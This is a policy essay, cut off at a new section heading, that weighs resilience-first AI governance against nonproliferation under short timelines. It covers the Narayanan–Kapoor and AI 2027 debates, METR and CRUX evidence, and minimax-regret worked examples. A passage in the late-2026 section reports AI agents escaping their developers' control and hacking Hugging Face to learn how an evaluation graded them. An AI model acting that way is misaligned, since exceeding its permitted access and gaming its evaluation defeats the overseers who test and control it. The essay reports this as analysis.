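# Resilience-first AI policy if transformative AI arrives within a few years

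## The resilience agenda and the claim that it helps in every future

Under resilience-first AI policy, governments put most of their effort into preparing society for harm from artificial intelligence (AI), and comparatively little into controlling who may build powerful systems. Resilience is a society's capacity, built in advance, to withstand, limit and recover from harm. Measures that build it include screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing vulnerable software, protecting whistleblowers and hiring officials who understand the technology. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight release (publishing a model's numerical parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it).

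The approach now appears in official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) devotes a section to societal resilience as an extra layer of defence when technical safeguards fail, though it calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, December 2026) presents a guide for governments that cannot estimate how likely or severe many AI harms are. The guide recommends reducing vulnerabilities, keeping harm from spreading and preserving the capacity to adapt.

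Much of the appeal of resilience policies is that they should help whether AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, or changes the world abruptly. A policy that helps, or at least does no harm, in every future considered is called a no-regret policy. The claim that resilience policies meet this standard is harder to defend if timelines are short, meaning that AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, or that automates AI research, arrives within a few years. The best-known advocates of resilience doubt that this will happen and designed their agenda for a different future.

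### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew that picture in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Some readers misunderstand the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that they never meant mundane or predictable. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species whose arrival suspends the usual relationship between technology and society.

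Their argument depends on how quickly AI moves through four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models' capabilities need not change the economy just as suddenly.

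Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is electrification. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and the gains did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, built by the health-records company Epic, missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

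Their figures on chatbots are weaker support now. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Régis and colleagues cite newer OECD data in which the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. This growth is fast but starts from a low base, so it fits either picture of the future reasonably well.

AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and a long causal chain separates deployment from the advance in the laboratory. Policymakers can intervene at every link. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. This claim matters a great deal under short timelines, because if the outside limits hold, society still has years to adapt after a sudden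 advance in the laboratory. But AI that matches top humans at everything could also design the products, run the trials and reorganise the firms, which would loosen those limits. The AI Futures Project takes this view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and emerge capable enough to make the limits irrelevant.

The other half of the thesis is about where to put defences. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this training will always be brittle, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. For example, someone planning a phishing attack, which uses deceptive emails to steal passwords, may ask one model to collect public profiles and another to write a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model that drafts the email cannot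 distinguish phishing from marketing. The defences that work are downstream of the model: email filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and trained staff. Narayanan and Kapoor would also put the main defences against AI-enabled bioweapons downstream, at the points where someone buys materials or orders DNA. They say the same about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user.

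The point about context holds even if progress is fast, because a far more capable model that sees only a request for an email still lacks the context to determine what the email is for. Pace does matter for downstream defences, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, took decades to become effective against human attackers.

### Resilience among four ways to govern a technology

Narayanan and Kapoor took their concept of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who in *Resilience* (2017) define it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They split this capacity into two parts. In their example of a storm that hits a local electricity network, the first part is how few households lose power, and the second is how quickly the company restores it.

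They compare resilience with three older approaches. Risk analysis estimates dangers in advance and reduces them to an acceptable level. Precaution restricts a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. The four approaches differ in whether they act before harm (ex ante) or after it (ex post), and in whether they permit the technology by default or restrain it.

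| | Permits by default | Restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a self-driving car accident) |

Marchant and Stevens, who give these examples, knew of the worry that a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, might destroy humanity. They judged such risks too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the benefits of AI, and recommended monitoring plus measures such as kill switches. They placed the modified flu virus under precaution because its escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, and they say that, in general, the case for precaution is much stronger when likely risks are serious and irreversible.

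Marchant and Stevens therefore assigned AI to resilience because they judged in 2017 that the danger was "distant". Under short timelines, that judgement no longer holds. Whether the risk then belongs in the same category as the flu virus depends on whether the harm would be irreversible, which people who accept short timelines still dispute, but the 2017 article doesn't settle the matter for that future. Marchant and Stevens also wanted to combine resilience with the other approaches, using less precaution where strong resilience measures are already in place.

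"After harm" also needs a qualification, because a stockpile or a backup system is used after something goes wrong but has to be built beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They want society both to limit the damage when harm occurs and to make harm less likely when a shock occurs, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or a sudden jump in what attackers can do. Their version of resilience therefore includes a good deal of work in advance, and even some ex-ante rules, which are legal duties that apply before any harm.

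### The robustness test

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against splitting the difference between people who fear superintelligence and people who fear ordinary misuse of AI, because the two threats call for opposite defences. Defending against a superintelligence calls for central control over AI and limiting access to a few actors, while defending against terrorists, cyberattackers, would-be autocrats and exploitative companies calls for spreading power and resources, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. A compromise could easily be too loose to contain a superintelligence and still tight enough to entrench a few large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for transparency, which helps on either view, and for research money, which funders can sensibly split between the camps.

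They also reject the usual method of weighing policies by the probability of each outcome, arguing that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. They propose two principles instead. The first, value pluralism, is that governments should prefer policies acceptable to people with a wide range of values, and avoid restrictions on freedom that people could reasonably reject. The second, robustness, is that policymakers should prefer policies that remain "helpful, or at least not harmful", if the key assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

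They argue that nonproliferation fails this test because it does damage if AI is a normal technology. It reduces competition and leaves many applications dependent on the same few models, so one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also doubt that it would work, because the know-how is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and malicious actors can ignore a licence requirement. They even argue that nonproliferation makes AI risks worse in the long run, because it pushes developers to give AI systems more autonomy and access to resources.

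The test is a good one for a government that cannot tell which camp is right, but it is easy to meet. A programme that delivers nothing until after the danger has passed counts as "not harmful", even though it has used up money and attention.

### Four groups of policies, three of them "no regret"

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the resilience policies that people have proposed into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Their judgement |
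|---|---|---|
| Broad societal resilience | Protecting the free press, equitable labour markets and other foundations of democracy | No regret |
| Prerequisites for defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | No regret |
| Measures that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, defences against identified risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | No regret |
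| Measures that help if AI is normal | Competition, including through open model releases; wide availability of AI for defence; several regulators instead of one | May make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

The conditional policies in the bottom row help if AI develops gradually but may do harm if it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend that governments pursue them cautiously "for now", while improving their readiness to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

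They therefore claim less than the slogan that resilience is no-regret implies. They apply the label to three groups of measures but not to the group that contains open release, the most contested item on the list. They also don't apply it to the general spread of AI through the economy, which they argue for separately because of its benefits. They propose to support that spread through workforce training, open government data and a more reliable electricity grid. They warn public agencies against moving too quickly, and mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

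By the paper's own description, the conditional policies do not pass the robustness test. Open releases could do harm if the assumption that AI is normal proves wrong, and a critic can fairly ask why this is tolerable when nonproliferation is rejected because it could do harm if the assumption proves right. Part of the paper's answer is that a licence requirement restricts people's freedom based on a disputed belief, which a liberal state should not do, whereas permitting a release restricts nobody. The rest is the proviso about changing course, which only works if a government notices the change early enough and can still undo what it has allowed. The policies in the group differ a lot in how easily they can be undone, since a legislature can merge two regulators but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

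The no-regret label is also worth checking for the other groups. The third is defined by its title as interventions that would help regardless of the future of AI, so the question is whether its examples fit that definition. Whistleblower protection probably does, but a defence against an identified risk fits only if it is ready before the attack.

### What the opposing camp signed

The best evidence for the modest version of the claim comes from people who expect the abrupt future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write "AI 2027", a scenario, also from April 2025, in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In November 2025 the three published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the group together and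 wrote the first draft.

The statement defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a broadly normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if developers built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely because they believe strong AGI cannot come out of a laboratory alone and needs a slow feedback loop with the real world. But they concede that if it did happen, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They would therefore have to defend a resilience policy under short timelines on grounds other than the normal-technology thesis.

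Several policies do have other grounds, since both sides endorsed them as sensible in any future:

- investment in alignment research, without relying on alignment as the last or only line of defence;
- no autonomous control by current AI over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions;
- mandatory transparency about safety measures, independent audits during and at the end of training, stronger whistleblower protection, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers;
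- technical expertise inside government to track what AI can do and how it spreads;
- diffusion of AI through the economy, which they call "generally good" while disclaiming any wish to force AI into everything as fast as possible;
- government vigilance against a secret intelligence explosion, meaning rapid gains from AI-run AI research that a company keeps hidden.

Most of this list comes from the second and third groups. It leaves out open-weight release, competition between developers and multiple regulators, as well as licences and bans. The two camps agreed on the policies the essay had called no-regret and did not include the conditional ones, which is roughly what one would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor had separated the two kinds correctly.

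The two sides agree more on the direction of these policies than on how large they should be or whether they would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to manage AI in large part through controls outside the model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think this is true only of weaker systems. They expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would leave alignment as what matters. Hardening a power grid is harmless on both views, but on the second it may be far from enough.

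The item about secrecy is in some tension with the original thesis. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". But in the joint statement they agree that rapid, hidden improvement would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They think much of the danger comes from the secrecy, which would prevent oversight and coordination. Still, a footnote in Asterisk quotes them admitting that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

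### The position in late 2026

Events in 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to write more about AI safety. In May they argued against emergency powers over AI companies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. AI agents then escaped their developers' control in a series of incidents. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which is more than 13,000 words long and is their most substantial writing on safety since the original essay.

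On 10 November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe AI as a transformative general-purpose technology, but say its effects will still depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

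STABL takes a position between two groups. One expects superintelligence to sweep aside every obstacle, a view the paper attributes to many AI executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's harshest critics. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. In drug development, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. The second group accepts that delay, while STABL asks how trials could safely become faster. Removing such bottlenecks to get AI's benefits sooner also weakens some of the limits behind the 2025 essay's confident forecast of a gradual future.

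The largest change concerns recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of very fast progress and saw no use in planning for anything beyond their own horizon. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it. They suspect common tests are misleading because those tests measure tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced quickly. They are therefore running an evaluation project called CRUX on long, open-ended work, including AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the exercise regularly as the models improve.

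## Setting up the test: which futures to compare and how to measure regret

Whether a policy helps in every future depends on which futures are compared. Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to check what happens if their assumptions prove wrong, but a government that considers only mild surprises will find that nearly every policy passes. Three futures cover most of the current disagreement. They differ in how fast AI's capabilities grow and how fast society adopts it, which Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat as separate questions.

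| Future | Capabilities | Diffusion | Closest to the views of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Improve steadily, with people still directing the research | Takes decades | Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 |
| Uneven | Improve very quickly | Still slow, because organisations and laws change slowly | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in late 2026 |
| Fast | AI automates AI research, which leads to strong AGI within a few years | Quick, at least among AI companies, governments and armed forces | The AI Futures Project |

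The uneven future is the one the founders of STABL now expect. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. This future needs its own row because attackers and institutions adopt technology at different speeds. A hospital may take years to approve an AI tool that a criminal group can use on the day it is released.

In a related objection to the normal-technology thesis, the AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Against their example of the failed sepsis software, the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this use mostly bypassed the doctors' institutions. In the group's own scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military.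 AI companies face little regulation and know the tools better than anyone, so slow diffusion elsewhere would hardly delay the automation of AI research, which could turn an uneven future into a fast one.

The line between the two is blurry. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen say in a footnote to the joint statement in Asterisk that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans in most jobs long before it does so in nearly all of them.

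### Evidence that the fast future is close

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half of the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

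A task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. If the trend held, models would handle tasks of about 270 hours, or seven working weeks, by late 2027, and tasks of more than a working year by late 2028.

METR estimates each task's difficulty from how long it took the humans who finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to 27 hours, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only a little over four months of progress, so the error affects the timing of the fast future much less than it affects the horizon estimate.

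In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens inferences from the early part of the trend. Current horizons are well above 30 minutes, where difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, though few of the tasks in such analyses are very long.

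More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By the AI Futures Project's account, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

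The estimate nevertheless changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert it into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than on the world's best human team with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the definition of strong AGI.

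Their supporting calculations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them extend the same recent acceleration and others start from self-reports of how much AI adds to researchers' work. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that these would overturn the main conclusion.

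Their earlier record is also a reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. The November update puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be true, because the first figure covers many indicators and the second covers only the speed-up of research, but the second relies on evidence that is mostly not public.

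Automated research might also stop short of strong AGI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats early automation and an intelligence explosion as separate conclusions. Better models supply more research labour, which helps produce better models. An explosion requires each turn of this loop to come faster than the last, even with a fixed supply of computing power. Davidson now finds the case for early automation much stronger, but he updated only moderately towards an explosion because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later. In that case, the world might have automated AI research and remain in the uneven future for some time.

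### Evidence against it

The most careful evidence on the other side is the CRUX study, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but whose contents were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a prediction model is facing unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and hardware for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

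The agents were good at engineering but lacked judgement. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the substance of the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.

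Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the work. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.6 Sol as a check on one paper, and developers have released stronger models since. A more important limitation, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving numbers that a computer can check, agents that cannot write a good conference paper could still automate a large part of it.

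METR's newest tests show a similar weakness. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so it works best where a computer can check them.

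Companies' internal data support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of slightly more than five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail the extrapolations by about a year and a half, which would delay the fast future without ruling it out. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than this between June and October, and this widening gap is a far stronger objection to the fast future than a constant lag would be.

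Narayanan's own case is partly conceptual. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a July keynote, he points out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean an automatic search through minor design changes, which developers have used for years, or the replacement of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He distinguishes self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of the four implies any of the others. Self-improvement might soon make models much faster and cheaper, since speed and cost are easy to measure. He doesn't see how it would do the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. He adds that clinical trials would still take 10 to 15 years.

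He also reports that, over roughly two years of model releases, accuracy on two sets of tasks rose dramatically but reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task and whether it detects its own failures.

This is a strong argument against sudden economic transformation, but it is less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker can tolerate many failures and needs no clinical trial. Breaking into a computer system is also a task whose success is easy to check. If Narayanan is right about which abilities improve fastest, the result looks more like the uneven future than the gradual one.

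### How the shared forecasts of 2025 have done

The joint statement in Asterisk can be checked against events, because people on both sides signed the same predictions. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science". They thought AI might match the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

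The forecast about science failed early, at least for mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The same month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Most researchers had assumed that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, but an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

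One can partly defend the forecasters on the word "science", because a computer can check a proof, people chose many of the problems, and none of these results required an experiment on cells or people. But in his July keynote Narayanan allowed for a few counterexamples to AI's lack of creativity in narrow areas of mathematics, and within months there were more than a few. Both camps underestimated how far progress on checkable problems would go, including the AI Futures Project, which expected faster change than its opponents.

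The forecasts about ordinary life are holding up better so far. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, so there is no sign of mass replacement of workers. The past year therefore provides strong evidence against gradual capabilities but almost none against slow diffusion. It doesn't show whether the uneven or the fast future is coming.

### Regret

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual method of weighing each outcome by its probability, because they see no reliable way to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. There is no record of past cases, like the one an insurer uses to estimate the chance of a car accident, and no precise model, like the rules and deck a poker player uses to calculate odds. Estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

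Recent changes in forecasts give them some support. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. A year later, their group gave roughly even odds of it arriving before 2028. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but a law that takes two years to pass cannot keep up with revisions this large.

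A government can use regret to compare policies without those probabilities, but dominance is a simpler place to start. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. The government can then discard the dominated policy, however likely it thinks each future is.

Most real choices involve no dominance, because each policy wins somewhere. The next step is to calculate each policy's regret, the gap between what it achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there:

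*regret of a policy in a future = best score any available policy gets in that future − this policy's score in it*

Each policy has one regret per future. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The rule doesn't use probabilities, because each regret is calculated within a single future and only a policy's largest regret counts.

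Despite its name, a no-regret policy can have high regret, because it can help a little in every future and still fall far short of something else the government could have done. A policy has zero regret in every future only if it is the best policy in each one, which is a much harder standard.

Comparing regrets also addresses only half of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. They doubt estimates of consequences as well as probabilities, and say that even whether a policy helps or harms is uncertain. A table of regrets consists entirely of estimates of consequences. The rule also can't handle infinite losses, so the test can't treat human extinction as infinitely bad.

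Once a future is on the list, it counts as much as any other, however unlikely it is, so a single far-fetched scenario could determine the answer. We therefore still have to consider probability when choosing which futures to include, and the evidence on timelines helps with that choice. Nobody can extract a reliable percentage from METR's trend or the CRUX reviews, but together they show that leaving out the fast future would be a mistake.

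### A worked example

A government might have to decide whether to take an irreversible step, such as allowing the publication of a very capable model's weights. It could take the step now, wait while keeping both choices open, or restrict the step for good. The scores below are invented. Higher is better, zero means no change from today, and the number in brackets is the regret.

| Policy | Gradual future | Fast future | Maximum regret |
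|---|---|---|---|
| Act irreversibly now | 10 (0) | −60 (50) | 50 |
| Wait | 8 (2) | −15 (5) | **5** |
| Restrict for good | 2 (8) | −10 (0) | 8 |

In the gradual future the best available score is 10, so waiting has a regret of 2 and permanent restriction a regret of 8. In the fast future every policy leads to losses and the best available score is −10, so acting now has a regret of 50 and waiting a regret of 5. No policy dominates another. Minimax regret favors waiting because its maximum regret, 5, is the lowest, although waiting isn't the best policy in either future.

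If the government compared only each policy's worst score, it would choose permanent restriction instead, because −10 is better than −15 or −60. Minimax regret is less pessimistic because it also counts the benefits that restriction gives up in the gradual future.

To keep the arithmetic short, the table leaves out the uneven future, in which models are strong and institutions are slow. Adding it could raise the maximum regrets but not lower them. Permanent restriction would overtake waiting only if waiting fell more than 8 points short of the best policy in that future, which would require waiting to be a serious mistake there. It could be for a step that mainly helps defenders, but it is hard to see why it would be for one that mainly helps attackers.

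The verdict is sensitive to some of the scores. If waiting scored −19 in the fast future instead of −15, its maximum regret would be 9 and permanent restriction would win. Restriction would also win if its score in the gradual future were 6, as it might be if Narayanan and Kapoor overestimate the damage that nonproliferation does to competition. Supporters of openness would dispute the −60 for acting now in the fast future. If other actors were going to take the same step anyway, acting now might do only slightly more harm than waiting. If acting now scored better than −15, it would have the lowest maximum regret, and at −10 or better it would dominate both alternatives.

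The argument depends on a few numbers, and the table shows which ones. Someone can defend an irreversible step by arguing that it would do little extra harm even in the fast future, without having to prove that future impossible.

Minimax regret also has a defect, because adding an option can change how the existing ones rank. Suppose someone adds a worldwide halt to AI development, scoring −5 in the gradual future and 0 in the fast one. The best score in the fast future is now 0, so waiting's regret there rises to 15 and restriction's to 10. The maximum regrets become 60 for acting now, 15 for waiting, 10 for restriction and 15 for the halt. Under this rule, the government should now restrict for good, although the scores for waiting and restriction haven't changed and it doesn't choose the halt. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised this feature in 1954. Whoever decides which options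 belong on the list can influence the result, so the list should contain only policies that a government could carry out.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting does well in the table because the government learns something before it commits. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it. If better information may arrive later, the expected benefit of building has to exceed its cost by enough to make up for the lost choice, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) similarly showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their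 averages choose irreversible projects too readily.

The same reasoning gives a simple threshold. Let *b* be what waiting costs in the gradual future, *L* the loss it avoids in the fast one and *p* the probability of the fast future. Acting now gains *b* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so it is better on average only when

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *b* / (*b* + *L*).

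In the table, *b* is 10 − 8 = 2 and *L* is 60 − 15 = 45. The threshold is 2/47, or about 4%. A government should act now only if it thinks the fast future is less likely than that.

This reintroduces probability, but the government only has to decide whether it is above or below 4%. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project's lower figure of 35% is five times too high would still put the probability at 7%, and should still wait.

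But the threshold is only as reliable as the values of *b* and *L*. If waiting lost 6 points in the gradual future, because hospitals and small firms went without useful tools, the threshold would rise to about 12%. If instead acting now scored −20 in the fast future, making *L* only 5, the threshold would be 29%. With both changes it would be 55%, so anyone who thought the fast future less likely than not should act now. Minimax regret ignores how likely each mistake is, so it would still favour waiting in that last case, with a maximum regret of 6 against 10 for acting now.

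The option value of waiting also depends on the government learning in time. Suppose that the government recognises the fast future with probability *q*, and otherwise takes the irreversible step and ends up at −60. Waiting then scores −60 + 45*q* on average in that future. The threshold doubles to about 8% if *q* is 50%, and rises to 31% if *q* is 10%, because a government that will probably miss the warning gains little by waiting.

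The effect on minimax regret is greater. If this average counts as waiting's score in the fast future, waiting's regret there is 50 − 45*q*, which is below restriction's maximum of 8 only if *q* is above 93%. With the scores in the table, then, waiting beats a permanent restriction only if the government almost never misses the signal. Advocates of waiting therefore need good early warning, with indicators chosen in advance as triggers, at least as much as patience.

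Option value can also favour acting early. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the land stays wild while its owner decides, so waiting keeps both choices open. But time lost before building a defence cannot be recovered, so delay may be the irreversible choice. A government that waits two years before training security staff loses two years of training, and in the fast future it may not be able to make them up.

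### How a no-regret policy can fail

A policy that looks harmless in every future can still fail because it cannot be undone, arrives too late, or uses up money and attention needed elsewhere.

Whether a policy is reversible depends on how long repeal would take as well as on whether the law allows it. A legislature can repeal almost any statute, but if repeal takes two years and there is only one year to act in the fast future, the policy is effectively irreversible. Short timelines therefore make some policies irreversible that would be reversible in a gradual future. Before a government calls a measure no-regret, it should know who could reverse it, how long that would take and whether the people who benefit from it could stop them.

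Lateness is easier to overlook because it does no visible damage. It depends on defence time, the time from the decision to build a defence until it covers most of those exposed. A programme with a defence time of five years may be excellent in the gradual future but contribute very little if the danger comes in two. It would still pass the robustness test, but its regret could be large, because a cruder defence that covered most people within a year might have prevented much of the loss. Partial coverage helps, but when attackers can look for whoever is still unprotected, it reduces losses by less than the share of people covered.

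The last kind of failure appears only when policies compete for the same resources. Suppose, again with invented scores, that a public education programme scores 3 in the gradual future and 1 in the fast one, while the same money spent on emergency repairs to critical software would score 2 and 20. The education programme helps in both futures, so it meets the usual definition of no-regret, yet its regret in the fast future is 19. This problem matters more for some policies than others. Legal protection for whistleblowers costs little and takes hardly anything from other defences. But a plan to secure every hospital and water utility needs the same few skilled engineers as several other plans, so officials have to decide which systems those engineers will fix first.

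## Open-weight release and why it cannot be undone

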